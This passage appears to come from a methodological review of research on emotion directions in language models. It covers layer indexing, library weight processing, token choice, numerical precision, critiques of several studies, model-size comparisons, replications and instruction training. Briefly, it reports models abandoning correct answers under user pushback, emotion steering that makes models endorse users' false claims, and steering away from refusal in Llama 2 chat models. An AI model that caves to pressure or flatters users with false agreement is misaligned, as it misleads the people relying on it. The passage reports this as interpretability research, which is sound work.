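Jeong tested this match for *Shared Emotion Geometry* because TransformerLens did not support four of the twelve models. Jeong ran the instruct version of Llama-3.2 3B in both libraries and compared the vectors for 21 emotions at layer 11, which is hidden_states[12]. The average cosine similarity was 0.999998 and the lowest was 0.999997. The two tables of distances between emotions had a rank correlation of 0.99999. Rounding would produce differences this small. The test covers one layer of one model, but both libraries read the same quantity, so there is little reason to expect other middle layers to differ.

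Someone who instead reads hidden_states[11] gets the output of layer 10. The mistake is easy to miss because neighbouring layers usually give similar directions. But in Gemma-4-E4B, where the valence correlation fell sharply from one layer to the next, an off-by-one error would turn a strong result into a weak one.

The rule may fail for the last layer. Models apply a final normalisation after it, and the forum user asks whether the last entry is taken before or after that step. If after, the last entry differs from hook_resid_post, and a sudden change in the directions there may come from the normalisation rather than the layer. A hook on the last layer's output always gives the stream before normalisation, so comparing it with the last entry shows which case applies in any model.

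Token positions are similarly easy to get wrong. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* warns that the library adds a start token to the beginning of any text by default, which shifts every other token one position later. The library also pads shorter texts in a batch, on the right by default. The final position of a shorter text is then padding, so a researcher who wants the text's last token has to find the last position before the padding.

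### Weights that change on loading

A library can also alter the stream. The older TransformerLens loader makes four changes to a model's weights by default. They don't affect its predicted probabilities, but some change what a hook records.

| Setting | What it does | Effect on recorded numbers |
|---|---|---|
| center_writing_weights | Removes the average entry from everything added to the stream | Changes the stream |
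| fold_ln | Moves the normalisation's weights into the next matrix | Changes activations recorded just after normalisation |
| center_unembed | Removes the average from the vocabulary matrix | Shifts all vocabulary scores equally |
| fold_value_biases | Moves a constant from the attention heads to the attention part's total | Changes single heads' outputs |

Only center_writing_weights affects a direction taken from the residual stream. It subtracts the average of an activation's entries from each entry, so (3, 1) becomes (1, −1), which has a cosine of 0.45 with the original. With thousands of entries the effect is usually far smaller, because centering removes only one of thousands of dimensions, but it can be large if a concept shifts most entries the same way.

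This change doesn't affect the predictions of models such as GPT-2, because their normalisation, LayerNorm, subtracts the average anyway. Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral use RMS normalisation, which doesn't subtract it, so centring could change their predictions. For these models, the TransformerLens guidance is to turn off the centring that normally accompanies fold_ln. Jeong's near-perfect match came from a Llama model, so it doesn't show that the two libraries would also agree on GPT-2 with the default settings.

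The defaults changed in TransformerLens 3.0, which introduced an interface that keeps the original weights unless the user asks for processing. Moving a GPT-2 script from the old loader to the new one can therefore change its vectors, even if the model and texts stay the same. *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes the command that restores the old behaviour, and recommends it for reading vocabulary scores off the middle layers. Papers can prevent confusion by reporting the library version and these settings.

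### One token or an average

Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over most of each story, while Jeong recorded a single token, either the last one in each prepared passage or the one at the midpoint of each generated story.

Emotion is spread unevenly over a text. When Sofroniew and colleagues projected their stories back onto the emotion vectors, the projections were highest where the text expressed the emotion or gave grounds for inferring it. Suppose a 200-token story has a fear signal of 1 at 40 tokens and 0 at the rest, and each token also has unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 2. Averaged over the story, the signal is 0.2 and the standard deviation of the unrelated variation is 2/√200 ≈ 0.14. A single token has a signal of at most 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The average is therefore more reliable than even a well-chosen token if the variation is independent between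 tokens. In a real story, topic and style affect every token, so the variation isn't independent and the advantage is smaller.

Reading only the middle token of a story has the drawbacks of reading any single token, and the choice of token is arbitrary. It may be "terror", "the" or a comma, and it changes with the story's length. With only ten stories per emotion, the effects of these arbitrary tokens can make up much of the vector.

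The activation at the last token can reflect the entire text, but it also depends on the token itself and on what the model predicts will come next. If one passage ends in "alone" and another in an exclamation mark, their last-token activations differ for reasons other than emotion. Ending every text with the same words, as Wang and colleagues do, removes the differences caused by the token itself.

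Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, compared activations at the last position with two averages in the instruct version of Llama-3.2 1B. They put each of 36,308 GoEmotions comments into a prompt asking the model to identify the emotion, then sorted the activations into as many clusters as there were labels. They measured how well the clusters matched the labels with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. The table gives the result at the best layer for each method.

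| What they recorded | 28 emotion labels | 4 sentiment labels |
|---|---|---|
| Last position of the prompt | 0.171 | 0.129 |
| Average over the comment | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| Average over the whole prompt | 0.042 | 0.003 |

Reading the last position worked nearly four times as well as either average on the 28 labels. But the prompt gives this position an advantage because the model is about to name the emotion there, so the activation probably includes the answer. Using the comment without the request lowered the match from 0.171 to 0.106. The best match also came late in all seven models that Iyer and colleagues studied, at 76 to 94 percent depth, which is consistent with the activation being close to becoming an answer.

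Averaging over the whole prompt can also give two comments with the same emotion different averages just because their lengths differ. If the instruction takes 40 tokens, a 10-token comment makes up 20 percent of the average and a 40-token comment makes up 50 percent. The Claude recipe starts at the 50th token of a story, which leaves out any such fixed opening.

An average over tokens can contain information about emotion even if it clusters poorly. Clustering follows whatever varies most, which may be topic or length, while a direction computed from labelled examples can pick out a smaller source of variation. Khan and colleagues averaged over tokens, and their cleaned vectors still detected emotions well in comments from the same dataset. Iyer and colleagues did not report classifiers for the two averages, so their comparison covers only which activations form emotional clusters in a 1-billion-parameter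 model.

### The token before the reply

In a conversation, the token also determines whose emotion the activation reflects. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's feelings differ from those Claude would be expected to express. In one, the user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure they're nothing to worry about. They took the activations at the punctuation ending the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", and projected them onto the emotion vectors. They then let Claude write 20 tokens and averaged the projections over those.

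Projections at the colon correlated at 0.87 with those over the reply, compared with 0.59 for projections at the end of the user's message. Squared, these correlations give 76 and 35 percent of the variance, so the colon is a much better guide to the emotion of the coming reply. The activation at the colon is computed before Claude writes any of the reply, so the match can't come from the reply's own vocabulary.

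The researchers used only eight prompts and chose them to make the two positions differ. When a user is happy and Claude shares the happiness, the end of the user's message might work nearly as well as the colon. The projection on "loving" also rose at the colon in every scenario. If the correlation pools different emotions, a constant rise like this throughout Claude's turn would increase the correlation regardless of the prompt's content.

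The experiment also shows that researchers can compute a direction at one kind of token and apply it at another. These vectors came from averages over stories, yet they gave informative readings at a single colon. A sensible procedure is to compute a direction from an average, which reduces random error, and then read it at the token that fits the question. That would be the colon for a question about the coming reply and the user's own tokens for a question about the user.

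### Numerical precision

Computers store activations with a limited number of digits, and subtracting one mean from another can magnify the rounding error. In the common 16-bit format fp16, neighbouring values between 512 and 1,024 are 0.5 apart. If an entry is 1,000.3 on frightened texts and 1,000.1 on neutral ones, the two values round to 1,000.5 and 1,000.0, and the difference grows from 0.2 to 0.5. In bf16, another 16-bit format, neighbouring values in this range are 4 apart, so both entries round to 1,000 and the difference becomes 0.

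These errors partly cancel over many texts whose values vary. They matter most when activations are large and nearly identical, as in the base version of Gemma-3 1B, whose fp16 calculations broke down partway through the model. Jeong suggests repeating the extraction in bf16 or in a 32-bit format. Bf16 can store numbers above fp16's limit of 65,504, so it would help if the activations exceeded that limit, but it would round the differences more coarsely. The 32-bit format avoids both problems.

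Rounding can also have larger effects where a model makes an all-or-nothing choice. Each layer of Mixtral has several MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* explains that a tiny numerical error can change which experts the model uses, which can change the output by much more than the original error. Similarly, when a model generates text, rounding can decide between two possible next words with almost equal scores, and everything after that word may be different.

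### Jeong's decomposition

In *Shared Emotion Geometry*, Jeong tried to measure how much the extraction method, its detailed settings and numerical precision each matter. The study compared four sets of emotion vectors from the instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B:

- **A:** the model reads prepared passages, at 16-bit precision.
- **B:** the model writes stories, with different settings from C.
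- **C:** the model writes stories at 16-bit precision, with the settings of *Extracting and Steering*.
- **D:** the original vectors from *Extracting and Steering*, for which the model wrote stories at 8-bit precision to save memory.

Jeong compared the sets using their dissimilarity matrices, which list the distance between each pair of emotions. The rank correlation between two matrices is 1 if they order the pairs identically and about 0 if they are unrelated.

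| Sets | What differs, according to Jeong | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | Method: reading or writing | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| B and C | Eight settings | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| C and D | Precision: 16-bit or 8-bit | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| A and D | All of these together | 0.409 | 0.325 |

Jeong concludes that the eight settings matter more than whether the model reads or writes, and that two studies using "generation-based" extraction may therefore not be comparable. Jeong also warns against treating a correlation between two studies as the effect of any single difference between them. For example, reading the table's last row as the effect of precision would overestimate the similarity in Mistral and underestimate it in Llama. The warning is sound, but the separate effects are much less certain than they appear in the table.

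**The eight settings.** Jeong changed all of these together, so the correlations of 0.019 and 0.033 can't show which ones matter:

| Setting | One version | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Five templates | One |
| Samples per emotion | Ten | One |
| Choice of next token | Always the likeliest | Random |
| Maximum length | 256 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Token recorded | Midpoint | Last |
| Layer | Middle | Selected by average cosine |
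| Chat template | Yes | No |
| Baseline | Neutral stories | Mean over emotions |

The number of samples could explain much of the result by itself. A vector from one randomly generated story is mostly random error unless directional agreement is very high. Random error in either table lowers the correlation between them:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations each procedure would have with an independent repeat of itself. If repeats with ten samples correlated at 0.6 and repeats with one sample at 0.1, two procedures that measured the same geometry would correlate at only √0.06 ≈ 0.24. For the correlation to fall to 0.03, the single-sample table would have to be almost pure noise, or the other settings would have to matter as well. Jeong did not report repeats, so we can't tell which.

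As in *Extracting and Steering*, the ten samples may include duplicates, because C used the same five templates and always chose the most likely next token. Jeong reports 50 samples in one place and ten in another, but either way there may be only five distinct stories per emotion.

It is also unclear what B is. The main text says it is the 8-bit vectors from the earlier study and is identical to D, but a figure caption describes it as a 16-bit run. B can't be identical to D, because in Mistral B's correlation with C is 0.019 and D's is 0.215. The list of settings makes sense only if B is a separate run with one prompt and one sample, but the caption says B used the earlier study's settings, which are supposed to be C's.

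**Reading or writing.** A and C differ in method and also in several of the eight settings. For A, Jeong recorded the last token at layer 13 in Mistral and layer 12 in Llama, and subtracted the mean over 21 categories. For C, Jeong recorded the midpoint at the middle layer and subtracted a neutral-story baseline. The change of baseline alone can rearrange the cosines. For Mistral, the correlation of 0.091 is hardly distinguishable from zero. Twenty emotions form 190 pairs, and if these were independent, the correlation between unrelated tables would typically vary by about 1/√189 = 0.07. The pairs share emotions, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

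The comparison of C and D comes closest to changing only precision, but the model generated its own stories each time. If rounding changes a single word, the rest of the story can differ, along with its midpoint. The correlations of 0.215 and 0.527 therefore combine the effect of precision on the activations with the effect of recording different texts. Running the 8-bit and 16-bit models on the same stories would separate the two effects.

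The results for Mistral also don't fit Jeong's explanation. A and D differ in method and precision, while A and C are both at 16 bits, so under that explanation A should agree better with C. Instead, A's correlation is 0.409 with D and only 0.091 with C. In Mistral, C agrees poorly with all three other sets, which suggests that C's few stories gave an unusual or very noisy table. In Llama, A agrees about equally well with C (0.355) and D (0.325), so precision made little difference to that comparison.

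A better experiment would start from one set of settings and change them one at a time, which takes nine runs for eight settings, including the baseline. Repeating every run with new stories would bring the total to 18 and show how closely repeats of the same procedure agree. A correlation of 0.2 between two procedures would indicate a real difference if repeats of each correlated at 0.9, but would be little evidence of one if repeats also correlated at 0.2.

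## How directions differ between small and large models

Larger models might have better concept directions. Small models might lack the directions altogether, separate similar concepts less clearly, or write incoherent text under steering that leaves large models coherent. The best layer might also change with model size. For emotions, the evidence differs for each of these possibilities.

### Small models have the directions too

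Two billion parameters are enough for a clear valence axis. The main axis of Hollowell's emotion vectors matched human ratings about as well in the smallest Gemma 2 models as in the largest. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg extracted a pain direction from 25 models. According to Hollowell, it separated painful sentences from matched controls about equally well from 2 to 72 billion parameters, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00 across two datasets. Van der Ben and colleagues tested two open models much smaller than Claude and found a higher peak valence correlation than Claude's in one and a lower peak in the other.

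The smallest model with evidence of this kind is GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Steering it toward calm removed the anger that a separate classifier had detected in its text. These studies don't show whether emotion directions disappear below some model size.

### Separation by model size

In *Extracting and Steering*, Jeong found no consistent effect of size on the average cosine between 20 emotion vectors, where a lower value was supposed to mean better separation:

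| Model | Type | Stories | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | Base | – | 0.598 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Instruct | 0.357 | 0.665 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Base | 0.633 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Instruct | 0.441 | 0.596 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 0.439 | 0.597 |
| Mistral 7B | Instruct | 0.442 | 0.601 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Base | 0.531 | 0.630 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Instruct | 0.493 | 0.606 |

SmolLM2 has the lowest value of the four instruct models when the directions come from stories and the highest when they come from passages, so the ranking depends on the extraction method. With passages, the base version of Gemma-3 1B scores as well as Mistral 7B, although the Gemma model's activations barely change from one text to another. Jeong ran the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models at 8-bit precision and the smaller ones at 16-bit, which mixes any effect of size with an effect of precision. The table therefore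 doesn't show whether size makes a difference.

Iyer and colleagues ran a better test on seven instruct models, using 36,308 GoEmotions comments. They asked each model to choose one of 28 labels for every comment, and separately trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the model's activations. The table gives both results as macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and counts every emotion equally. A perfect score is 1.

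| Model | Model's own answer | Classifier on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.055 | 0.376 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.225 | 0.404 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.242 | 0.378 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.208 | 0.368 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.250 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.245 | 0.365 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.289 | 0.401 |

Larger models in each family gave better answers, but the classifier scores show no such trend. Llama-3.2 1B could hardly name the emotions, yet a classifier could read them from its activations almost exactly as well as from those of the 8-billion-parameter model. Within this range, size seems to affect how well a model uses this information to answer more than how much of it the model has. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the classifier learned the annotators' labelling habits from about 25,000 comments, while the models saw only a list of labels.

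Clustering the activations without labels shows no consistent trend with model size either. The clusters' best match with the 28 labels improved with size across the three Llama models, fell from Gemma-2 2B to 9B and hardly changed in Qwen. In all seven models, the activations separated most cleanly into two clusters, which roughly corresponded to positive and negative comments.

Zhang and Zhong found that classifiers separate emotions better in larger Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. Because of that result, Hollowell tested Gemma 2 by assigning each new story to the nearest of the 171 emotion averages, which worked about equally well at all three sizes. The results may differ because Zhang and Zhong used small nonlinear networks as classifiers. They may also differ because Zhang and Zhong's smallest model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and the improvement could be concentrated among the smallest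 models.

### Testing the twelve-model study

In *Shared Emotion Geometry*, Jeong argues that emotion representations mature as models get larger. Across twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, anisotropy tended to fall as size increased. Its rank correlation was −0.88 with activation width and −0.82 with parameter count (reported p = 0.001 for parameter count).

That p-value assumes the models are independent, but they are six base models and their instruct versions. Averaging each pair leaves six points, and the correlation with parameter count is still −0.83, but the p-value rises to 0.058. One of the six pairs is Gemma-3 1B, whose base version was numerically unstable at the precision Jeong used. Without that pair, the correlation is −0.70 and the p-value is 0.23.

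Llama is the only family in the study with two sizes, and its anisotropy does not clearly decline with size. From 3 to 8 billion parameters, anisotropy fell from 0.649 to 0.642 in the base models and rose from 0.627 to 0.680 in the instruct models. Even a well-established decline would reveal little about emotions, because subtracting a baseline removes the offset that anisotropy measures.

In Jeong's other main trend, the standard deviation of the cosines between the 21 emotion vectors falls with model size (−0.89). Jeong assumes that a high standard deviation means clear differentiation. On that assumption, larger models would differentiate the emotions less, yet Jeong concludes that they differentiate them more.

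The standard deviation makes more sense as a measure of how many directions the emotions occupy. The participation ratio, D, is a standard count of these: it is 1 if all the variation lies along one axis and k if k axes share it equally. For vectors of length 1, the average squared cosine over all pairs, including each vector with itself, equals 1/D. Suppose the cosines between different emotions have an average of −0.05, as the subtraction of the mean roughly guarantees, and a standard deviation of s. For 21 emotions,

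D = 21 / (1.05 + 20s²)

Larger models spread the 21 vectors over more directions. D is 6.4 for the base version of Gemma-3 1B (s = 0.333), 15.3 for base Qwen2.5 1.5B (s = 0.127) and 17.2 for Mistral 7B Instruct (s = 0.093).

A model's emotion vectors can spread over more directions without capturing finer emotional distinctions. Vectors made up only of random error would spread almost evenly over the 20 available directions, and the vectors from most of Jeong's models are close to that even spread. Each emotion had only a few passages, so features such as a passage's setting or wording could account for much of the spread. A larger model that represents more of those details would also have a higher D.

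The same problem affects the study's finding that five model families arrange the emotions almost identically. Among the instruct models, the pairwise rank correlations between dissimilarity matrices ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, with the highest between the two Llama models. But the vectors for every model came from the same passages. If the "sad" and "gloomy" passages both mention rain, those two vectors may be close together in every model for that reason. The correlations show that the models represent these texts similarly, but shared emotion concepts may explain only part of the similarity.

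The instruct version of Gemma-3 1B correlated with the five families at 0.53 to 0.63. The base version correlated at about 0.2 with those families and with its own instruct version. Jeong treats the base model as being at an immature stage that larger models have passed. Numerical error explains the low correlations equally well, given how unstable the base model's calculations were.

Jeong also compared two models that respond very differently to repeated pushback from a user. Qwen2.5 1.5B abandoned a correct answer in 8 of 10 scenarios and Llama-3.2 3B in 2 of 10, yet their dissimilarity matrices correlated at 0.81. Jeong concludes that the difference in behaviour arises after the emotion representation. That may be true, but the matrices record only the distances between emotion vectors, not how strongly each model activates those vectors under pressure or how much they affect its answers.

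### One family at three sizes

Hollowell's Gemma 2 comparison avoids several of these problems by using the same large set of stories and the same method for all six models. The table shows the share of the 171 vectors' variance that lies along their main axis, the participation ratio, and the correlations of the first two axes with human ratings of valence and arousal.

| Model | Main axis (%) | Participation ratio | Valence | Arousal |
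|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 31.6 | 6.90 | 0.711 | 0.499 |
| 2B instruct | 31.9 | 6.88 | 0.764 | 0.363 |
| 9B base | 29.9 | 7.34 | 0.715 | 0.577 |
| 9B instruct | 29.2 | 7.61 | 0.777 | 0.554 |
| 27B base | 26.7 | 8.39 | 0.720 | 0.668 |
| 27B instruct | 27.3 | 8.27 | 0.772 | 0.578 |

The main axis accounts for less of the variance in larger models, the opposite of what Hollowell predicted. The drop between the 2- and 27-billion-parameter models is about 39 times its standard error in both the base and the instruct versions, and it also appears without removing neutral components. Larger Gemma models therefore use more directions for emotions, but this doesn't make individual stories easier to classify. Hollowell suggests testing whether the variance outside the leading axes helps predict an emotion or its human ratings.

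The apparent improvement in arousal with model size is less certain. Reading the 2-billion-parameter base model one layer later removes almost all of it. The second and third axes together recover arousal about equally well at every size, so increasing model size may only shift arousal onto the second axis.

Even these models differ in more than size. Google trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions by distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger one's predictions, and trained the 27-billion-parameter version from scratch. A difference between the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions could therefore come from either size or training method.

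### Where the direction sits

Jeong found only a weak relation between model size and the best relative depth (−0.48, p = 0.11). The selected layers were at 54 percent depth in Qwen, 41 percent in Mistral and 38 to 39 percent in the two Llama generations, and Jeong proposes that depth is characteristic of the model family. But only Llama has two sizes here. Agreement between a base model and its instruct version shows little about families, because they are the same network at two stages of training. Even between these versions, the depth moved from 54 to 46 percent in SmolLM2 and from 35 to 58 percent in Gemma-3. Jeong also chose the layers by lowest average cosine, which can select a layer for reasons unrelated to emotion.

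Other methods give different depths for the same model. For Qwen2.5 3B, Khan and colleagues tested emotion detection and chose a layer halfway through, while Iyer and colleagues found that their clusters matched the labels best at least three-quarters of the way through.

The relative depth at which the emotions reach their later arrangement can vary with model size, even within a family. In Gemma 2, Hollowell looked for the first layer where the arrangement of the emotions closely matches the arrangement two-thirds of the way through the model. That layer was 7 of 26 in the 2-billion-parameter models and 9 or 10 of 42 in the 9-billion-parameter models, about a quarter of the depth or less. In the 27-billion-parameter models it was layer 23 of 46, or half the depth.

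Another change occurs at the same layer. For 140 emotions whose names are single tokens, Hollowell passed each vector through the model's final normalisation and vocabulary matrix and ranked the emotion's own word among the 256,000 tokens. In the two smaller sizes, the median rank was already around 4,000 or 5,000 after the first layer. In the 27-billion-parameter base model, it started near 128,000, the rank expected by chance, and was still about 25,500 at layer 21 before falling to 6,300 at layer 23.

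The largest model may still have emotion directions before layer 23. Its embedding table already contains valence information, and the vocabulary matrix may not reveal the early directions. Hollowell proposes repeating the test with a readout trained separately for each layer. For now, a layer that works at one-third depth in Gemma 2 9B is a poor guide to the 27-billion-parameter model, where the emotions do not yet have their later arrangement at that depth.

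### Steering nine small models

Jeong's steering experiments in *Extracting and Steering* covered nine models with up to 3 billion parameters. The table shows how much steering toward happiness raised the projection on the happy vector, and how the output's perplexity changed when the steering strength rose from 0.005 to 0.05. The last column gives Jeong's classification in plainer words.

| Model | Rise in projection | Perplexity, weak | Perplexity, strong | Outcome |
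|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M base | 61 | 29.8 | 52.1 | Coherent |
| Gemma-3 1B base | 7,591 | 39.8 | 25.1 | Repetitive |
| Gemma-3 1B instruct | 4,363 | 60.5 | 19.6 | Repetitive |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B base | 528 | 78.8 | 958.8 | Degraded |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B instruct | 533 | 40.8 | 958.8 | Degraded |
| Gemma-2 2B base | 136 | 29.8 | 5.0 | Coherent |
| Gemma-2 2B instruct | 173 | 47.5 | 41.4 | Coherent |
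| Llama-3.2 3B base | 16 | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | Degraded |
| Llama-3.2 3B instruct | 23 | 28.7 | 1,252.9 | Degraded |

We can't rank the models by their rises in projection, because Jeong scaled each added vector to the length of the model's activations. At a strength of 0.02, the added vector has length 2 for an activation of length 100 and length 200 for an activation of length 10,000. This effect doesn't depend on the angles between activations, so it is separate from the anisotropy that Jeong says explains much of the difference between models. Dividing each rise by the activation length would remove it.

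The smallest model stayed coherent, while the largest produced the least predictable text. Jeong concludes that architecture matters more than size.

However, Jeong added the vector at every layer, so models with more layers received more additions. At a strength of 0.05, the additions could sum to 0.6 times the activation's length in GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and 1.4 times in Llama-3.2 3B, which has 28, if that length stayed constant and the additions didn't cancel out. The number of layers can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2 has 26 and remained coherent by Jeong's classification.

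Some of the labels are doubtful too. Base Gemma-2's text has a perplexity of 5.0, lower than that of either repetitive Gemma-3 model, so it may also be repetitive. Both Qwen models have a perplexity of exactly 958.8 at high strength, which suggests identical output or a copying error. Strong steering also made Qwen switch to Chinese words related to the emotion, such as one meaning "invade" for hostility. A language model trained mainly on English would give those words a high perplexity even where they made sense.

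The earlier study classified both the base and instruct versions of Gemma-3 as repetitive. In *Shared Emotion Geometry*, Jeong instead calls the base version degraded and the instruct version coherent at low strengths, but the paper's examples from the base model include "contemplation contemplation contemplation", which is plainly repetition.

The experiments can't show whether well-separated vectors steer better, because only the two Llama-3.2 models and base Gemma-3 appear in both the separation and the steering results.

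### Steering over a wider range of sizes

The Pythia models differ mainly in size, so they allow a more controlled comparison. Billa steered five of them, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, toward one-word answers. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 of 23, and the average increase in the target word's probability grew from 1.1 to 3.7 percentage points. Billa's measure of whether a layer can already produce the right word also rose, from 0.055 to 0.118. Both that measure and the number of steerable concepts levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

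Larger models also answer more questions correctly, which may account for some of this result. In Gemma 2 2B, Billa's measure at its best layer, close to the end of the model, was far higher on questions the model answered correctly than on those it got wrong. A small Pythia model may be hard to steer toward "Europe" because it poorly represents which countries are in Europe. The result therefore applies to factual concepts and may not extend to emotions, which much smaller models already represent.

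For refusal, *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found the opposite trend across three chat models, with steering having less effect in larger ones. The paper suggests that the extra computation in a larger model overwhelms the added vector. But three models are too few to establish the exponential curve the paper fits, and a multiplier that suits a small model may be too weak for a large one.

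*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) compared Llama 3 8B and 70B Instruct at different steering strengths. Both models reached the same peak effect, but the 70B model needed more strength to reach it, and its curve of effect against strength looked like the 8B model's curve stretched horizontally. The 70B model's text also deteriorated less at high strengths. The larger model would therefore seem harder to steer if both were tested at the same moderate strength, but with the strength tuned for each model, it would do as well and tolerate larger errors in the strength setting.

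This is the best evidence of an advantage for larger models, but it covers only two models from one family and averages over behaviours. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites other work in which larger models were not necessarily easier to steer, and traits were often easier to steer in one direction than in the other.

Models can also differ in how much the choice of direction matters. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a vector for the intended task had a normalised effect of 0.824 in a Llama model, while four other vectors of equal length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In a Qwen model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random vector and 0.612 to 0.665 for three vectors computed for comparison. Without those three vectors, both models would have seemed to respond specifically to the intended task,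 so studies that compare steering across models need the same controls in each model.

### Replications in larger open models

In *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, Hong repeated much of the Claude study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 171 emotions, 205,200 stories and vectors from layer 21 of 32. The vectors detected emotions well. In nine of 12 short scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it, the matching vector scored highest among 12 vectors. When Hong varied a number in the prompt, such as a dose of Tylenol, the projections onto the vectors moved in the expected direction for 19 of 24 prompt-emotion pairs.

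As in Claude, the projections also tracked the model's preferences between activities. The correlation with preference was 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile".

Steering mostly had the opposite of the expected effect on preferences, with only three of the 35 emotion vectors moving them in the expected direction. Across the emotions, the correlation between how an emotion's projection tracked preference and how steering with its vector changed preference was −0.962, compared with 0.85 in Claude. Adding the "content" vector lowered the steered activities' ratings by 4.6 Elo points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector raised them by 0.7.

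Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training. Positive emotions raised the scores of helpful activities but lowered those of unsafe and unpleasant ones by more, so the average change was negative. The average would then be a poor summary of the effect. An earlier run on the same model weakens this explanation. It used 30 emotions and only 1,500 stories, and all ten vectors that Hong tested moved preferences in the expected direction. The safety training was the same in both runs, so something about the vectors or the procedure must have contributed to the reversal.

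The effects in Llama were also tiny, at 4.6 compared with 212 for Claude. Hong notes that Llama's Elo scores covered a range of about 690 points, compared with 2,500 for Claude. Adjusting for this reduces the gap from a factor of 46 to about 13. Part of the remaining gap may be because Hong steered one layer, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues steered across the middle layers. A correlation can be strong even when every change is small, so −0.962 shows a consistent ordering of the emotions but not a strong influence on choices. Testing several layers and steering strengths, with random vectors for comparison, would show whether the reversed sign is a stable property of the model.

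The small first run also included Llama 3.1 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B but did no better overall on these tests. The 8B model met 7 of 11 criteria, the most of any model tested.

In the instruct models Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, the main axis of the emotion vectors again separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions. Steering toward happy, loving and proud makes both models more likely to endorse a user's false or dubious claims. The models are similar in size, but Gemma is stable only until the added vector is about 20 percent as long as the activation, while experiments on Qwen go up to 50 percent. Steering away from the positive emotions makes Qwen harsher, but not Gemma.

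### What instruction training changes

Emotion directions are already present in base models, and instruction training changes their arrangement little. In all three Gemma 2 sizes, the tables of cosines between the 171 emotions had a similarity above 0.99 between the base and instruct versions. Instruction training raised the valence correlation by 0.05 to 0.06 and lowered the arousal correlation by 0.02 to 0.14. All these changes were below the 0.15 threshold that Hollowell had set in advance, but that threshold was stricter than necessary, and a later analysis suggests that the small shifts are real.

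The emotion directions that moved most were similar across sizes. "Regretful", "remorseful" and "guilty" ranked high in every Gemma 2 pair. "Vindictive", "vengeful" and "spiteful" moved furthest at 27 billion parameters, but not at the smaller sizes. Hollowell tested whether training specifically displaces moral emotions about oneself, such as guilt, and found no detectable effect. The test included only seven such emotions, so it could have missed a large effect.

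Instruction training can change how strongly a model activates each emotion even when the arrangement of the emotion vectors stays stable. Hollowell also measured how closely activations on 500 neutral dialogues pointed along each emotion vector, before and after instruction training. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the largest decreases included "nostalgic", "regretful" and "guilty", and the largest increases included "resigned", "docile" and "nervous". These changes had correlations of only 0.23 and 0.17 with those in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, so they aren't evidence of a general effect of instruction training on mood.

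The results of Jeong's two studies are less consistent. In *Shared Emotion Geometry*, the dissimilarity matrices of the base and instruct versions correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 in the five families other than Gemma-3. Jeong contrasts these families with Gemma-3 and proposes that instruction training restructures only immature representations. That proposal rests on one Gemma-3 model, whose base and instruct versions both have anisotropy above 0.95, where Jeong considers cosines unreliable.

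In *Extracting and Steering*, instruction training lowered the average cosine from 0.633 to 0.441 in Llama-3.2 3B when the models wrote their own stories, but barely changed it in Mistral. Jeong interprets this as stronger emotion activity during writing in some model families. A simpler explanation may be that base Llama often failed to write the requested stories, so its "sad" stories weren't reliably sad. Giving the base and instruct models the same stories, as Hollowell did, removes this difference in story content.

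Instruction training may change a direction's effect on output more than it changes the direction itself. Xu computed a direction for explaining by analogy in base Gemma 2 models, but adding it changed their output far less than in the instruct versions. In the Llama 2 chat models, steering away from refusal worked much better than steering toward it. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* suggests that training had already pushed refusal close to its maximum, which would leave little room to increase it. If so, the apparent strength of a vector could depend on how much of the behaviour the model already shows.
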